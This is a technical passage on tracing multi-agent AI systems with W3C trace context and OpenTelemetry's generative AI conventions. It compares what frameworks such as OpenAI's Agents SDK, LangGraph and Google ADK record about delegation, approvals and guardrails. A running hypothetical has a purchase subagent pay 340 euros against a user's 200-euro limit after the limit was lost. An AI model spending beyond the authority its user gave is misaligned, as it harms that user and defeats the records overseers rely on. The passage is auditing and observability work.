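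The W3C Recommendation also covers only HTTP headers. It leaves the format for other protocols, which many queues use, to extensions and other organizations. The working group added more protocols to its planned specifications in 2020 but dropped them when W3C renewed the group's charter in 2025.

Some services break traces on purpose, because a shared identifier lets an outside company see that several requests belong together and draw conclusions about who sent them. W3C considers this risk more theoretical than practical, but it lets services restart the trace to avoid it and asks tracing vendors to keep restarts to a minimum. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's flight example, a restart at the airline would separate the airline's spans from everyone else's.

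Even if every agent passes on the identifier, the user might not see the whole tree. X-Trace let each organization keep its own reports and decide what to share. Organizations could use the common identifier to combine their records, but X-Trace didn't require them to. The user who wants a refund for the business-class ticket would still need the airline to share its records.

### When one operation has several causes

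Suppose the queue collects Mara's job and one from Idris, the orchestrator's other customer, and sends both payments to the railway in one call. The call has two causes, but an OpenTelemetry span can have at most one parent. If Mara's job becomes the parent, Idris's trace contains no payment, and Mara's trace contains a payment for two tickets.

Sigelman and colleagues found this problem in Dapper, where programs often batched several disk writes. One request then appeared responsible for the whole batch, which made its work look misleadingly large. X-Trace had a similar limitation when requests merged into one.

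Span links can connect the payment span to both Mara's job and Idris's. An investigator can then follow the payment back to both customers' traces, but can't get to the payment directly from either trace. The links don't divide up the total, so the developer would have to record each customer's share in attributes.

A link can also be useful when the program no longer has the earlier span's identifiers. According to *Otel.Trace.Link*, the documentation of a third-party library, the OpenTelemetry specification recommends keeping a link with all-zero identifiers if it has attributes or other trace data. If a queue kept only a job number, the program could record that number as an attribute of the link. The number would help an investigator only if the earlier trace also recorded it.

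### Baggage

So far, the 200-euro limit hasn't appeared in any of the traces. A developer could send it along as baggage, a set of key-value pairs that an application attaches to a request and that programs pass on from call to call. Over HTTP it has its own header:

```
baggage: maxPriceEUR=200
```

Applications can use baggage whether or not they use distributed tracing, according to *W3C Invites Implementations of Propagation format for distributed context* (2024), a repost of W3C's announcement. W3C's format for baggage was also a Candidate Recommendation in August 2025, and the working group expected to finish it in the second quarter of 2026.

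Baggage would have one advantage in Mara's case. The orchestrator left the limit out of its message to the purchase subagent, but its instrumentation would still have sent the limit to the subagent's software as baggage attached to the call.

Putting the limit in baggage might not have changed the purchase. Baggage reaches a language model only if the surrounding software puts it into the prompt, and the payment service enforces the limit only if somebody has programmed it to. The investigator may not see the baggage, because it is separate from the spans and appears in the trace only if a program copies it into a span's attributes. A queue that drops the `traceparent` value may well drop the baggage too, so the retry at 10:03 would again run without a limit. Some developers also put a user's identity in baggage, but a plain key-value pair doesn't prove that the user agreed to anything.

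### What a parent-child edge asserts

The edge from `a101` to `d404` means that the orchestrator's handling of the request started the purchase subagent's work. OpenTelemetry describes parent and child spans as "causally related operations", and Dapper's edges have the same meaning.

When a program opens a new span, its instrumentation normally records the span active in the current context as its parent. If the instrumentation has carried over the wrong context, the new span gets the wrong parent. Dapper sometimes connected unrelated events for this kind of reason, and Google gave developers a library to correct context propagation by hand.

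The edge does not record permission, because the orchestrator's call produces the same edge to `d404` whether or not its message includes the 200-euro limit.

A span's status doesn't show whether a payment was within the limit. A payment of 340 euros can complete successfully even if it is 140 euros over. OpenTelemetry's `Ok` status means that a developer or operator has judged that the operation completed successfully, and libraries normally leave the status unset unless there was an error.

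The identifiers don't prove who made a call, either. The `traceparent` header is unsigned, and W3C warns that an attacker could forge trace identifiers and make monitoring data unusable. If a malicious program learned the identifiers of Mara's request and sent them with its own payment, a payment service that accepted the header would record that payment as part of her booking. Tracing tools can't put Mara's name in the header to make the connection clearer, because W3C forbids personal information there.

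The tree also leaves out why an agent made a choice. The search subagent found six fares, and the purchase subagent paid for one of them. In the tree, both subagents' spans are children of the orchestrator's span, with no edge between them. The investigator can see that the search ended 17 seconds before the purchase began, but the tree would look the same if the purchase subagent had ignored the list of fares. PROV can record that the payment used the list with `used(payment1, fares)`. In a trace, a developer would have to add this connection as a link or an attribute.

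Sigelman and colleagues found a similar limit when they looked for the causes of slow requests. Dapper could show which part of the system was slow, but sometimes the cause was other requests ahead of it in a queue, which the slow request's own trace did not show. To protect privacy, Dapper also didn't store the contents of calls unless developers added some of them as annotations.

Traces can still help check rules written down elsewhere. Google used Dapper to monitor whether applications followed its policies on authentication and encryption. Dapper could also help confirm that applications with sensitive data were not communicating with unauthorized parts of the system. An auditor could compare the 340-euro payment with Mara's limit in the same way, if somebody had stored the limit and recorded which traces it applied to.

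## What do OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI record about an agent?

Most of the labels in the trace of Mara's booking are invented. Another company's developer could call the payment span `buy` and store the destination as `city`, and the trace would be just as valid. But a search for payments across both companies' traces would miss some. A semantic convention prevents this by fixing the span names and attributes in advance. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, distinguishes this from a common format for sending data. Two teams can produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means.

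OpenTelemetry maintains conventions for generative AI, and most of their attributes start with `gen_ai`. If one of these attributes named the person who delegated a task, or the limits on that task, an investigator could look up the authority behind a payment in the same way for any agent, whoever built it.

### How the conventions came to cover agents

OpenTelemetry formed a working group for generative AI in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an article by Greptime, which sells a database for such traces. The group began with single calls to a language model. It wanted different tools to use the same field names when recording the model's name, the response time and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

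OpenTelemetry added conventions for agents later. In October 2024, GitHub contributor gyliu513 (2024) requested conventions for agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents, in *AI Agent framework Semantic Convetion*. Release 1.39 added spans for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call tools that run in other programs. In January 2026, another contributor, wrisa (2026), proposed an operation for workflows that involve several agents. It was included in release 1.41, which was the current release in May 2026.

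Release 1.37 of the conventions replaced `gen_ai.system`, the attribute for the company that provides the model, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. It also changed instrumentation to record all of a conversation's messages in a few attributes. Previously, each message was a separate event, which made long conversations hard to search.

### What each agent operation records

Each convention specifies a span's name, kind and attributes. The kind is `CLIENT` for a call to another service and `INTERNAL` for work inside one program. Attributes have four requirement levels. Instrumentation must always record required attributes, and must record conditionally required ones when a stated condition holds, such as the agent having a name. It normally records recommended attributes, and records opt-in attributes only if the operator turns them on.

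The table summarizes the main attributes in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. It leaves out the `gen_ai.` prefix and the fields for errors and network ports.

| Span name | Kind | Required | Conditionally required | Recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `create_agent {agent name}` | `CLIENT` | `operation.name`, `provider.name` | The agent's ID, name, version and description; the requested model | Server address | System instructions |
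| `invoke_agent {agent name}`, remote | `CLIENT` | `operation.name`, `provider.name` | As above, plus `conversation.id` and `data_source.id` | Server address, model settings, token counts | Messages, system instructions, tool definitions |
| `invoke_agent {agent name}`, same process | `INTERNAL` | `operation.name`, `provider.name` | As for a remote agent | Model settings, token counts | As for a remote agent |
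| `invoke_workflow {workflow name}` | `INTERNAL` | `operation.name` | `workflow.name` | None | Messages |

A `create_agent` span usually describes the creation of an agent on a remote service. If the orchestrator created the purchase subagent this way, the span would record the new agent's name, version and model. But a company would probably create the subagent once and use it for every customer, so this span could be in a trace from months before Mara's request.

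The `invoke_agent` span comes closest to recording a delegation, since it covers the period in which an agent works on a task. But its agent attributes describe only the agent that does the work, not the caller. An investigator who wants to know which agent called the purchase subagent has to follow the link to the parent span, and if the store never received that span, the caller's name is missing too.

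OpenTelemetry defines `gen_ai.agent.id` as the unique identifier of the agent, not of a run, so if the purchase subagent is handling hundreds of jobs at once, all of their spans can have the same ID. The provider's name is a required attribute, but it can be wrong. Many companies offer models through OpenAI's programming interface, so the instrumentation infers the name and may record a company other than the one that runs the model.

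The definition of `invoke_agent` has also changed recently. An earlier version of the same document defined a single `invoke_agent` span, normally of kind `CLIENT`, which instrumentation could mark `INTERNAL` for agents in the same process. It recommended recording `gen_ai.response.model`, the model that actually answered. The two newer definitions don't include this attribute, so an investigator has to look for it on the spans of individual model calls.

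An `invoke_workflow` span groups the work of several agents. OpenTelemetry's definition of a workflow requires only a coordinated process, although Greptime describes workflows as following predetermined paths. Whether a system emits this span depends partly on its framework. In CrewAI, a group of agents is a "crew", distinct from any single agent, so instrumentation should report it as a workflow. In Google's ADK, the program that coordinates other agents is itself an agent, so instrumentation should report `invoke_agent` instead. Mara's booking could therefore start with either span. If it started with `invoke_workflow`, its first span would have no standard field for a conversation or an agent.

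The fifth operation, `execute_tool`, is an `INTERNAL` span for a tool call. Since release 1.41, the span's name must include the tool's name, according to Greptime. Its attributes include the tool's description, an identifier for the call and the tool's type. OpenTelemetry's attribute list, *Gen AI*, describes three types of tool. With a function, the agent writes the parameters and the client application runs the code. An extension calls an outside service from the agent's side, and a datastore lets the agent look up information.

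The attributes `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` record the call's arguments and results. For the purchase subagent, the arguments would include the price. Both attributes may contain sensitive data, and Greptime notes that instrumentation records them only where privacy policies permit.

### Model calls, memory and tools in other programs

An agent calls its model between tool calls to determine what to do next. Each model call produces a `CLIENT` span, such as `chat gpt-4o-mini`, that records the provider, the requested model, the model that generated the response, the token counts and the reason generation stopped. In Greptime's example of an agent that searches the web, model calls alternate with tool calls, and the recorded stop reason can be `tool_calls`. An investigator could use this to see that the purchase subagent's model generated a tool request just before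 the payment. The conventions also define operations for searching a collection of documents and for turning text into lists of numbers that a search can compare.

The conventions have since grown. In April 2026, *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, 2026) proposed a separate `plan` operation, because planning takes its own time and can fail in its own way. By August, Wang was listing `plan` among the project's agent operations, and also listed operations on an agent's memory. Neither is a predefined operation name in the older list of attributes. Wang adds that the spans for these operations don't reveal a model's private reasoning and exist only if the framework or other instrumentation emits them.

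MCP needed its own conventions because the agent's program and the tool's server tended to create separate traces, with nothing to connect them. Under the conventions, the agent's side opens a `CLIENT` span such as `tools/call get-weather`, and the server opens a `SERVER` span with the same name. If both sides pass on W3C's trace context, the server's span becomes a child of the client's. The attributes include the MCP method, the session, the protocol version and the request's number within the session.

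One tool call could produce two overlapping spans, one from the agent framework and one from the MCP library. To avoid this, MCP instrumentation that finds an existing tool span should add its attributes to that span instead of opening another.

### The Lyon booking with standard attributes

Suppose the timetable query is a local tool, the payment service offers its tools over MCP, and the queue dropped the trace context. The listing shows the first trace and the retry, using the conventions' names. It omits most repeated attributes and all but one of the model calls.

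```
trace 7c1e

a101  invoke_agent orchestrator              INTERNAL
      gen_ai.operation.name       invoke_agent
      gen_ai.provider.name        openai
      gen_ai.agent.name           orchestrator
      gen_ai.conversation.id      conv_52
  b202  invoke_agent search-agent            INTERNAL
        gen_ai.agent.name         search-agent
    c303  execute_tool query_timetable       INTERNAL
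          gen_ai.tool.name        query_timetable
  d404  invoke_agent purchase-agent          INTERNAL
        gen_ai.agent.name         purchase-agent
        gen_ai.agent.version      1.4.0
    9e77  chat example-model                 CLIENT
          gen_ai.response.finish_reasons  ["tool_calls"]
    e505  tools/call pay                     CLIENT
          gen_ai.operation.name   execute_tool
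          gen_ai.tool.name        pay
          mcp.method.name         tools/call
          error.type              timeout
    f606  add job to retry queue

trace 19d4

0a17  invoke_agent purchase-agent            INTERNAL
      gen_ai.agent.name           purchase-agent
      gen_ai.agent.version        1.4.0
  1b28  tools/call pay                       CLIENT
        gen_ai.tool.name          pay
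        gen_ai.tool.call.arguments  {"amount": 340, "currency": "EUR"}
  2c39  tools/call issue_ticket              CLIENT
        gen_ai.tool.name          issue_ticket
```

Because the subagents are separate programs, the orchestrator's instrumentation would normally also open a `CLIENT` span for each call to them. The listing omits these spans to keep the same tree as the previous trace. The job for the retry queue keeps its invented name because the generative AI conventions have no operation for a queue.

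This trace is easier to search than the earlier one. An investigator can find every call to `pay` by version 1.4.0 of the purchase subagent for all users, including both of Mara's payments. If the retry problem started with that version, the search would help show it.

The listing shows the 340-euro price only because the operator turned on recording of tool arguments. It doesn't show Mara's limit. If the operator also recorded messages, the limit would appear as text on `a101` but not on `d404`. As with text stored in PROV, a person would have to compare the price with the limit, because no standard attribute would contain the number 200 for a program to check.

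The conversation identifier is more promising. An investigator could have used it to connect the two traces, despite the lost trace context, if the queue had stored `conv_52` with the job and the retry's instrumentation had recorded it. OpenTelemetry intends the attribute for connecting messages within a conversation and requires it on `invoke_agent` spans when it is available. Instrumentation should fill it in when the framework or the service manages the conversation, and developers who manage conversations themselves may add it to other spans and logs.

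Still, conversations and delegations don't always match one to one. Mara might ask for the train in one message and a hotel in the next, with a different budget for each, and both tasks would share `conv_52`. She might also cancel the train the next morning in a new conversation, which would have a different identifier.

### Has OpenTelemetry finished the conventions?

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI were still unfinished in August 2026, although some descriptions make them sound settled. Business Tech Navigator, for example, writes of a "standardized span hierarchy". But its diagram of a trace includes `gen_ai.system`, which OpenTelemetry had already replaced, and `gen_ai.model.name`, which isn't in OpenTelemetry's list of attributes.

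The conventions also moved to a separate repository in 2026. OpenTelemetry (2026) created it on 5 May, and by late May it had 123 open issues. Release 1.42.0 of the main conventions, which Wang dates to June, then moved the definitions there. The old entries are now deprecated, but only because they have moved. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, on the old website, states that the project no longer maintains that page.

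Soon after the move, the front page of OpenTelemetry's new repository showed no published releases and had only "TODO" under "Schema URL". A schema URL identifies which version of the conventions a program follows. Without one, an investigator reading an old trace may have to infer the version from the attribute names.

When Wang checked the repository again on 21 August 2026, the conventions were still in "Development" and had no official release. Wang works at a company that sells an AI gateway with OpenTelemetry export, which has little reason to make the standard look less finished than it is. Without an official release, the last numbered version to include the full text seems to be 1.41 of the main conventions, with a small fix in 1.41.1 that didn't affect generative AI. In May, Greptime found no public date for a stable version.

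Because the conventions are unfinished, the names used in traces can vary. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that existing instrumentation based on release 1.36.0 or earlier should not change what it emits by default. Operators can choose the newest names with the `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` setting. If the search subagent's supplier has turned that setting on and the purchase subagent's supplier hasn't, one trace may contain both `gen_ai.provider.name` and `gen_ai.system` for the same kind of information. A search for only one of these names would miss one subagent's part of the booking.

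### Is there a field for the person who delegated?

The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's old documentation has 50 current `gen_ai` attributes and five deprecated ones. Twelve describe a request to a model, five count tokens, seven concern tools, and four describe an agent. None names the principal who delegated a task, the delegation itself, the scope of the permission, its expiry or an approval. The closest attributes for Mara's booking are these:

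| What an investigator needs | Closest attribute | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The principal: Mara | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | It doesn't identify anyone in the conversation. |
| The delegation to the purchase subagent | `gen_ai.agent.id` | It identifies the subagent but not who gave it the task. |
| The scope: one train to Lyon | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | It lists the tools the agent could call, not what Mara allowed. |
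| The limit: 200 euros | `gen_ai.request.max_tokens` | It limits the length of the model's output. |
| Expiry or cancellation | None | |
| Mara's approval of the fare | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label` | It gives the result of a quality check. |

The evaluation label is the closest match for an approval, since its example values include "pass" and "fail". A company could record Mara's decision as an evaluation called `HumanApproval` with the label "pass". But evaluations are meant for judging a model's response, such as whether it was relevant or correct, so another company's software would treat her approval as a quality score. There are also no evaluation attributes for who gave the approval or what price it covered.

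TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* comes to a similar conclusion. It argues that the conventions suit a developer looking for a bug, since they identify the software that ran and what went into each tool. But they have no terms for recording who authorized the agent or whether its limits held, which an auditor needs to know. TinyFish also complains that an operator can't use the conventions to set a budget for a task. That seems too much to ask of a tracing convention, which is meant to describe events. A field for recording a budget set elsewhere would be a smaller request, and it is the one that matters for Mara's refund.

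The attribute list predates the move to the new repository, which now includes additional operations and may also include an authority field. Wang described agent spans, MCP, message content and evaluations in August without mentioning such a field, but did not list every attribute.

### Proposals to record who started an agent

In April 2026, the contributor Krishnachaitanyakc pointed out in *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans* that all `invoke_agent` spans look alike, whoever started the agent. The proposed attribute would have partly distinguished them. Its value would be `agent` if another AI agent had delegated the work and `direct` for everything else, including users, ordinary program code and scheduled jobs.

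In the proposal, Krishnachaitanyakc argued that the parent-child links operators can already see between spans don't show whether one agent delegated work to another. If agent B's span is under agent A's, B ran during A's work, but the program could have started B for some reason other than A deliberately giving it a task. OpenTelemetry does treat a parent and its child as causally related, not just overlapping in time, but that doesn't establish that A decided to delegate to B.

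Krishnachaitanyakc listed signals in five agent frameworks that instrumentation could use to set the value, such as the handoff objects in OpenAI's Agents SDK. Some of these signals show an agent's deliberate choice better than others. In LangGraph, for example, one signal is a conditional connection between steps, which a developer may have written long before the run. The proposal would have recommended the attribute only where the value was known. It originally had a third value for orchestrators, but Krishnachaitanyakc dropped it because instrumentation couldn't reliably tell orchestrators from other agents.

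The attribute would work well in Mara's first trace, where the orchestrator's span would have the value `direct` and both subagents' spans would have `agent`. But on the retry, a queue started the purchase subagent. Because a queue is ordinary software, span `0a17` would probably have the value `direct` under the proposed definition. The run that spent 340 euros would then have the same label as Mara's own request, although the subagent was still carrying out the orchestrator's instruction. An operator who searched for delegated runs would miss it.

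Even a correct `agent` label wouldn't show which principal the work was for or what the subagent had permission to do. It might still be enough for Krishnachaitanyakc's goal, which was to help operators assign costs and estimate how far a fault had spread. In April the proposal was still open, and no one but its author had joined the discussion. The attribute isn't in the old list, so the project apparently hadn't accepted it before the move.

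### Additions from outside the project

PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, a third-party extension, adds a group of attributes beginning with `gen_ai.agent.handoff` for communication and delegation between agents. It also adds groups for workflows and tool calls. OpenTelemetry now covers both at least in part with `invoke_workflow` and `execute_tool`, so PlexusOne's claim that it lacks them is out of date. OpenTelemetry still lacks attributes for handoffs. A handoff attribute could show that the orchestrator had passed the purchase to the subagent, but an investigator would still need the limit that went with it.

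Microsoft's distribution of OpenTelemetry has a span for guardrails, which are automatic security checks on what an agent is doing. The span should be a child of the operation that the guardrail protects, and it can include details of the user. The distribution also defines a type for the guardrail's decision. A guardrail span under `tools/call pay` could record that a check had let the payment through. If the guardrail had not been configured with the 200-euro limit, it would have allowed the 340-euro payment, and the trace would contain an approval that Mara never gave.

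Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes project, proposes recording more about authority than OpenTelemetry does. Its *0033 Observability* proposal would add attributes for the outcomes of permission checks in cases where OpenTelemetry defines none, and would pass along the delegating user's identifier as baggage.

Arize AI maintains the main alternative vocabulary, OpenInference, which also uses OpenTelemetry's spans. OpenInference labels each span with a kind, such as agent, tool or guardrail, and has standard fields for a session and a user. The user field could attach Mara's identifier to the 340-euro payment, which no `gen_ai` attribute in the old list does. But like "user=mara" in the plain log, the field wouldn't show whether she had agreed to the fare.

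A company that needs more than this can add its own attributes, such as `acme.delegation.id` and `acme.max_price_eur`. Wang recommends keeping the standard attributes alongside custom ones so that general tools can still read the trace. But those tools wouldn't treat `acme.max_price_eur=200` as a limit, and the same is true of an attribute added in PROV.

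## What do agent frameworks and protocols record when one agent passes work to another?

OpenTelemetry's older attribute list has no field for a delegation, but agent frameworks can add their own fields. A framework's code starts the subagent and delivers the orchestrator's message, so it has access to the details of the delegation. How much of this the record of Mara's booking would include depends on the framework, how the orchestrator passed on the work, and whether the purchase subagent ran in the same program as the orchestrator.

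### Handoffs and subagent calls

In a handoff, an agent transfers control to another agent, which then answers the user. In a subagent call, the first agent keeps control, gets a result back and continues. C# Corner, a site for software developers, recommends a handoff when a specialist agent should be responsible for the reply, and a subagent call when it should do a limited piece of work and return the result.

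OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, supports both. The trees below show roughly how the first payment attempt would look in each case. The handoff tree follows a diagram from a Panaversity course in which a triage agent hands a customer to a billing agent. A "generation" is one response from the model, and a "function" is a tool call.

```
handoff

trace: book train
├── agent: orchestrator
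│   └── generation
├── handoff: orchestrator to purchase-agent
└── agent: purchase-agent
    ├── generation
    └── function: pay

subagent call

trace: book train
└── agent: orchestrator
    ├── generation
    ├── function: purchase-agent
    │   └── agent: purchase-agent
    │       ├── generation
    │       └── function: pay
    └── generation
```

After a subagent call, an investigator can follow the parent links from the payment up to the orchestrator. Those links don't reach the orchestrator after a handoff, because the purchase agent's span is beside the orchestrator's instead of under it. The handoff span connects the two agents. According to OpenAI's *Tracing module*, it exports its type and two other fields, `from_agent` and `to_agent`, which contain the agents' names and can each be empty. It has no field for the instruction, its limits or the person who gave it.

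The orchestrator's message is easier to find after a subagent call than after a handoff, because a function span exports the tool's input. The investigator could read the orchestrator's request to the purchase subagent and see that the 200-euro limit was missing. After a handoff, the investigator would have to look for the same information in the purchase agent's model calls. The SDK exports only the response's identifier for one type of model-call span, so the investigator would need another source for the text.

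The subagent tree also has a second generation, in which the orchestrator receives the result. If the payment had gone through at 340 euros, the orchestrator could have noticed at that point and the trace might show what it did next, whereas after a handoff the orchestrator has no later step.

OpenAI also offers the Agents API, which runs agents on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. OpenAI's *Tracing* includes a recorded session in which a root agent started two subagents that ran partly at the same time. Each subagent has its own agent span directly under the root agent, and so do the two tool calls that started them, both named `spawn_agent_call`. The parent links therefore show which agent started the subagents, but not which call started which subagent. To find the message that a particular subagent received, an investigator would have to match the details of the calls to the subagents.

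### What five frameworks trace

OpenAI turns tracing on by default in both products. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, the SDK's traces include model calls, tool calls, handoffs, guardrails and any spans the developer adds.

The SDK normally creates one trace for each run of an agent, so Mara's retry would get a new one. A developer could keep both runs in one trace by storing the first trace's identifier with the queued job and reusing it, or could link the two traces by giving them the same `group_id`. The Agents API creates a separate trace for each turn of a conversation. If Mara cancelled the booking in a follow-up message, the booking and the cancellation would be in separate traces, connected by the session.

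LangChain's two agent libraries, LangChain and LangGraph, can send traces to LangSmith, the company's monitoring platform, if the developer sets a few environment variables. The agent's code doesn't need to change. According to LangChain's *LangSmith Observability*, the traces record every step, including tool calls, model interactions and "decision points". For LangGraph, LangChain calls the record of each step a "run". The user's identifier appears only if the developer adds it as metadata, as in the SDK.

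Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) follows OpenTelemetry's conventions more closely, with spans such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`. Google's *Agent activity traces* lists `user.id` among the main attributes of model-call spans but not of tool spans, so the span for Mara's payment might not identify her. But ADK can place a tool call under the model call that led to it, and the investigator could then find her identifier in the parent span. The application still supplies the value, as in Google's Kotlin example, where the program passes `user123` as an argument when it runs the agent. Google's list of attributes still uses `gen_ai.system`, a name that OpenTelemetry has replaced.

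An optional ADK plugin records more about delegation. According to a guide hosted on skills.sh, it stores events in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and labels each tool's origin as `LOCAL`, `MCP`, `SUB_AGENT`, `A2A` or `TRANSFER_AGENT`. These labels should let an investigator distinguish subagent calls from transfers of control, even without the tree's structure.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also emit OpenTelemetry data. *Instrumenting AI Agents*, from the monitoring vendor Honeycomb, explains how to adapt the data to the standard conventions. Claude Code records the start of a subagent as a tool call, in a span named `claude_code.tool`. The span includes the type of subagent only if the operator sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`. Without that setting, an investigator can learn little more from the span than the tool's name.

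Honeycomb's suggested configuration renames that span to `invoke_agent`, followed by the subagent's type. It sets the agent name to "Claude Code" on every span except the one that starts the subagent, so the subagent's own model and tool calls are also labeled "Claude Code", although Honeycomb advises giving every subagent a distinct name. A search by agent name would therefore attribute the subagent's work to its parent.

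Honeycomb also recommends that the calling agent emit the `invoke_agent` span. One advantage is that the call would be recorded even if the called agent had no instrumentation.

| Framework | Tracing by default? | How delegated work appears | Approvals and guardrails | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents API | Yes | An agent span under the root agent, beside the call that started it | No separate span type | No field among the span details that OpenAI describes |
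| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, in normal server-side use | A handoff span, or an agent span inside a tool call | A guardrail span; approvals are in the saved state of the run | Optional metadata |
| LangChain and LangGraph, with LangSmith | After the developer sets environment variables | As steps of the trace | Only the general category of "decision points" | Optional metadata |
| Google ADK | After the developer sets up tracing and export | `invoke_agent` spans; the plugin adds labels | No separate span type in Google's list | `user.id` on model calls |
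| Claude Code | After the operator sets up telemetry | A tool span, with the subagent's type as an option | None among the attributes Honeycomb lists | None among the attributes Honeycomb lists |

Even ADK's `user.id` would only put Mara's name near the payment, like "user=mara" in the plain log.

Mara's limit could still be in the text of the recorded messages. Google Cloud's *Instrument ADK applications with OpenTelemetry* provides a sample agent that sends its prompts and responses to the developer's Google Cloud project. The sample's setup includes an option to keep personal information out of span attributes, so an investigator may need to look beyond the spans to find what she asked for.

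### Approvals and guardrail decisions

An approval is the closest that any of these frameworks comes to an authority record. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer can require approval for a tool, either always or when a function of the tool's arguments returns true. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes what happens when an agent calls such a tool:

1. The SDK doesn't execute the call. It records the call as a pending approval.
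2. The run pauses at the end of the turn and returns all pending approvals to the application.
3. The application shows them to a person and approves or rejects each one.
4. The application resumes the run from its saved state, which includes the decisions.

If `pay` had required approval, the orchestrator's missing limit would have mattered less. A pending approval includes the agent's name, the tool's name and its arguments, and it appears on the outermost run even when the tool belongs to a subagent. The application could therefore have asked Mara whether to let the purchase subagent spend 340 euros.

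The saved state then connects a decision to a specific call, which a trace of the payment alone would not do. But the SDK's `approve` function takes only the pending approval and some options, with no argument for who made the decision. The application could have asked Mara or one of the company's employees, or approved the call itself. With the SDK, the developer's own server handles approval decisions and stores state, so the developer would have to record the approver there.

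An approval can also cover more than the person saw. With the option `alwaysApprove`, the SDK allows every later call to the same tool for the rest of the run. Suppose the application uses this option and Mara approves a 180-euro fare. If the purchase subagent calls `pay` again for 340 euros in the same run, the SDK won't request her approval, because the stored decision applies to the tool and has no maximum price.

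The tracing module has no span type for approvals, so an investigator with only the exported trace may see a successful payment and no sign that anyone approved it. The developer could add a custom span containing the approver, the price and the time. Guardrails have a built-in span, but it exports only the guardrail's name and whether it was triggered. From a span with the name `price_check` and the value `false`, the investigator could not tell which price the guardrail had checked or against what limit.

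Other frameworks store approvals differently. Agno can pause the run and also create a separate database record, which the application finds and resolves before continuing the run. Strands Agents lists four attributes for an interruption: an identifier, a name, the reason and the human's response. None of these attributes records who responded.

Microsoft Agent Framework lets developers mark a tool as always requiring approval. *Human-in-the-loop approvals* (2026), a developer guide to the framework, warns that an agent could still run such a tool without approval, or run it twice, without a visible error. It recommends testing that an approved call runs once, a rejected call never runs, and a later message doesn't run the tool again. An investigator could make similar checks later, but only by comparing the approvals with the tool calls, which may be stored separately.

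### What happens at the MCP and A2A boundaries

Within one program, a framework can connect an agent's spans automatically. When a call goes to another program, the sender has to pass on the tracing identifiers and the receiver has to read them, or the two programs' spans won't be connected in one trace.

Most of these calls use MCP for tools or A2A, which Google introduced in April 2025 to connect agents to each other. An A2A agent publishes a short description of its skills, called an agent card, and other agents use it to decide which tasks to send.

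How a message travels determines where the sender can put the identifiers. Over HTTP, the sender can use the `traceparent` header. An MCP server can also run as a local program that exchanges messages with the agent through standard input and output, and OpenAI's SDK supports both. Local messages have no HTTP headers, so the sender has to put the identifiers inside the message, in a place where the receiver will look for them.

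Google states that ADK automatically passes trace context to outside services, so that a service called through a tool joins the agent's trace. ADK can only send the context, so a payment service run by another company still has to accept the identifiers and make its spans available.

Sometimes the developer doesn't control the sender either. With a "hosted" MCP tool in OpenAI's SDK, the model calls the remote server through OpenAI's platform rather than the developer's program, so the program's instrumentation probably can't add trace context to the call.

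OpenAI's recorded session shows an MCP tool call from the agent's side. The root agent called `demo_capability_probe`, and the call took 87 milliseconds. The span contains the server's label, the tool's name, the arguments and the response, but the example shows no child spans from the server. For Mara's payment, a similar span would show the agent's request for a 340-euro charge and the payment service's response, but not what the service checked before it accepted the charge.

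IBM's ITOps Observability Studio is a system of six agents that helps engineers monitor IT systems (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*). The agents use A2A to communicate with each other and MCP to use tools. Five of them record their model and tool calls with software based on OpenTelemetry, but each agent writes its own log, so an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents involved to follow one request. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing trace context over A2A would let engineers follow a request directly.

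One example is a request to analyse the costs of a computer cluster, draw charts and suggest savings. The orchestrator sends A2A tasks to five agents, which handle schema generation, schema mapping, queries, visualization and the management of stored traces. As with the plain log, matching entries by time could fail on a busy system, especially since these agents can run in parallel and delegate further tasks.

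Joining the logs would still leave a gap because the schema generation agent isn't among the five that Siddharth and colleagues list as instrumented. The engineer would see the orchestrator's task go out and a result come back, but nothing in between. Trace context can't fill this gap because it only connects spans that agents have emitted.

The orchestrator also uses keyword rules to choose agents, and calls its model only if no rule matches. In tests, the rules mistakenly sent many data requests that began with phrases like "Show me" to the visualization agent, although the model would have routed most of them correctly. Because the logs cover model and tool calls, an engineer might find that the wrong agent received a request but not which keyword rule sent it there.

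Siddharth and colleagues' system is evidence that using OpenTelemetry and A2A together doesn't automatically produce one trace. They tested each agent separately and did not measure how long it takes to join the logs or how often engineers make mistakes.

### Recording both ends of a message

A developer who controls both agents can record explicitly that one passed work to the other. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents `llmmas-otel`, a tool that developers add to an existing multi-agent system. The developer marks where the system's phases, agent steps, messages, tool calls and model calls begin and end, and the tool produces OpenTelemetry spans for them.

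Each message between agents can have two spans, `a2a_send` and `a2a_receive`. ("A2A" here means any agent-to-agent message, not only one that uses Google's protocol.) The sender's side puts the trace context into the message, and the receiver's side restores it and records how the two events are related. For the orchestrator's message to the purchase subagent, both spans might contain these values:

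```
source_agent.id    orchestrator
target_agent.id    purchase-agent
edge.id            orchestrator-purchase
message.id         msg_17
channel            booking
message.preview    Buy a ticket to Lyon. The fares are attached.
message.sha256     9f2c...
```

The last field is a hash, a short value calculated from the message's text. If the message changes on the way, the hash the receiver calculates will almost certainly differ from the sender's. If the message never arrives, the trace has a send span without a matching receive span. Either problem could go unnoticed if a single span covered the whole exchange.

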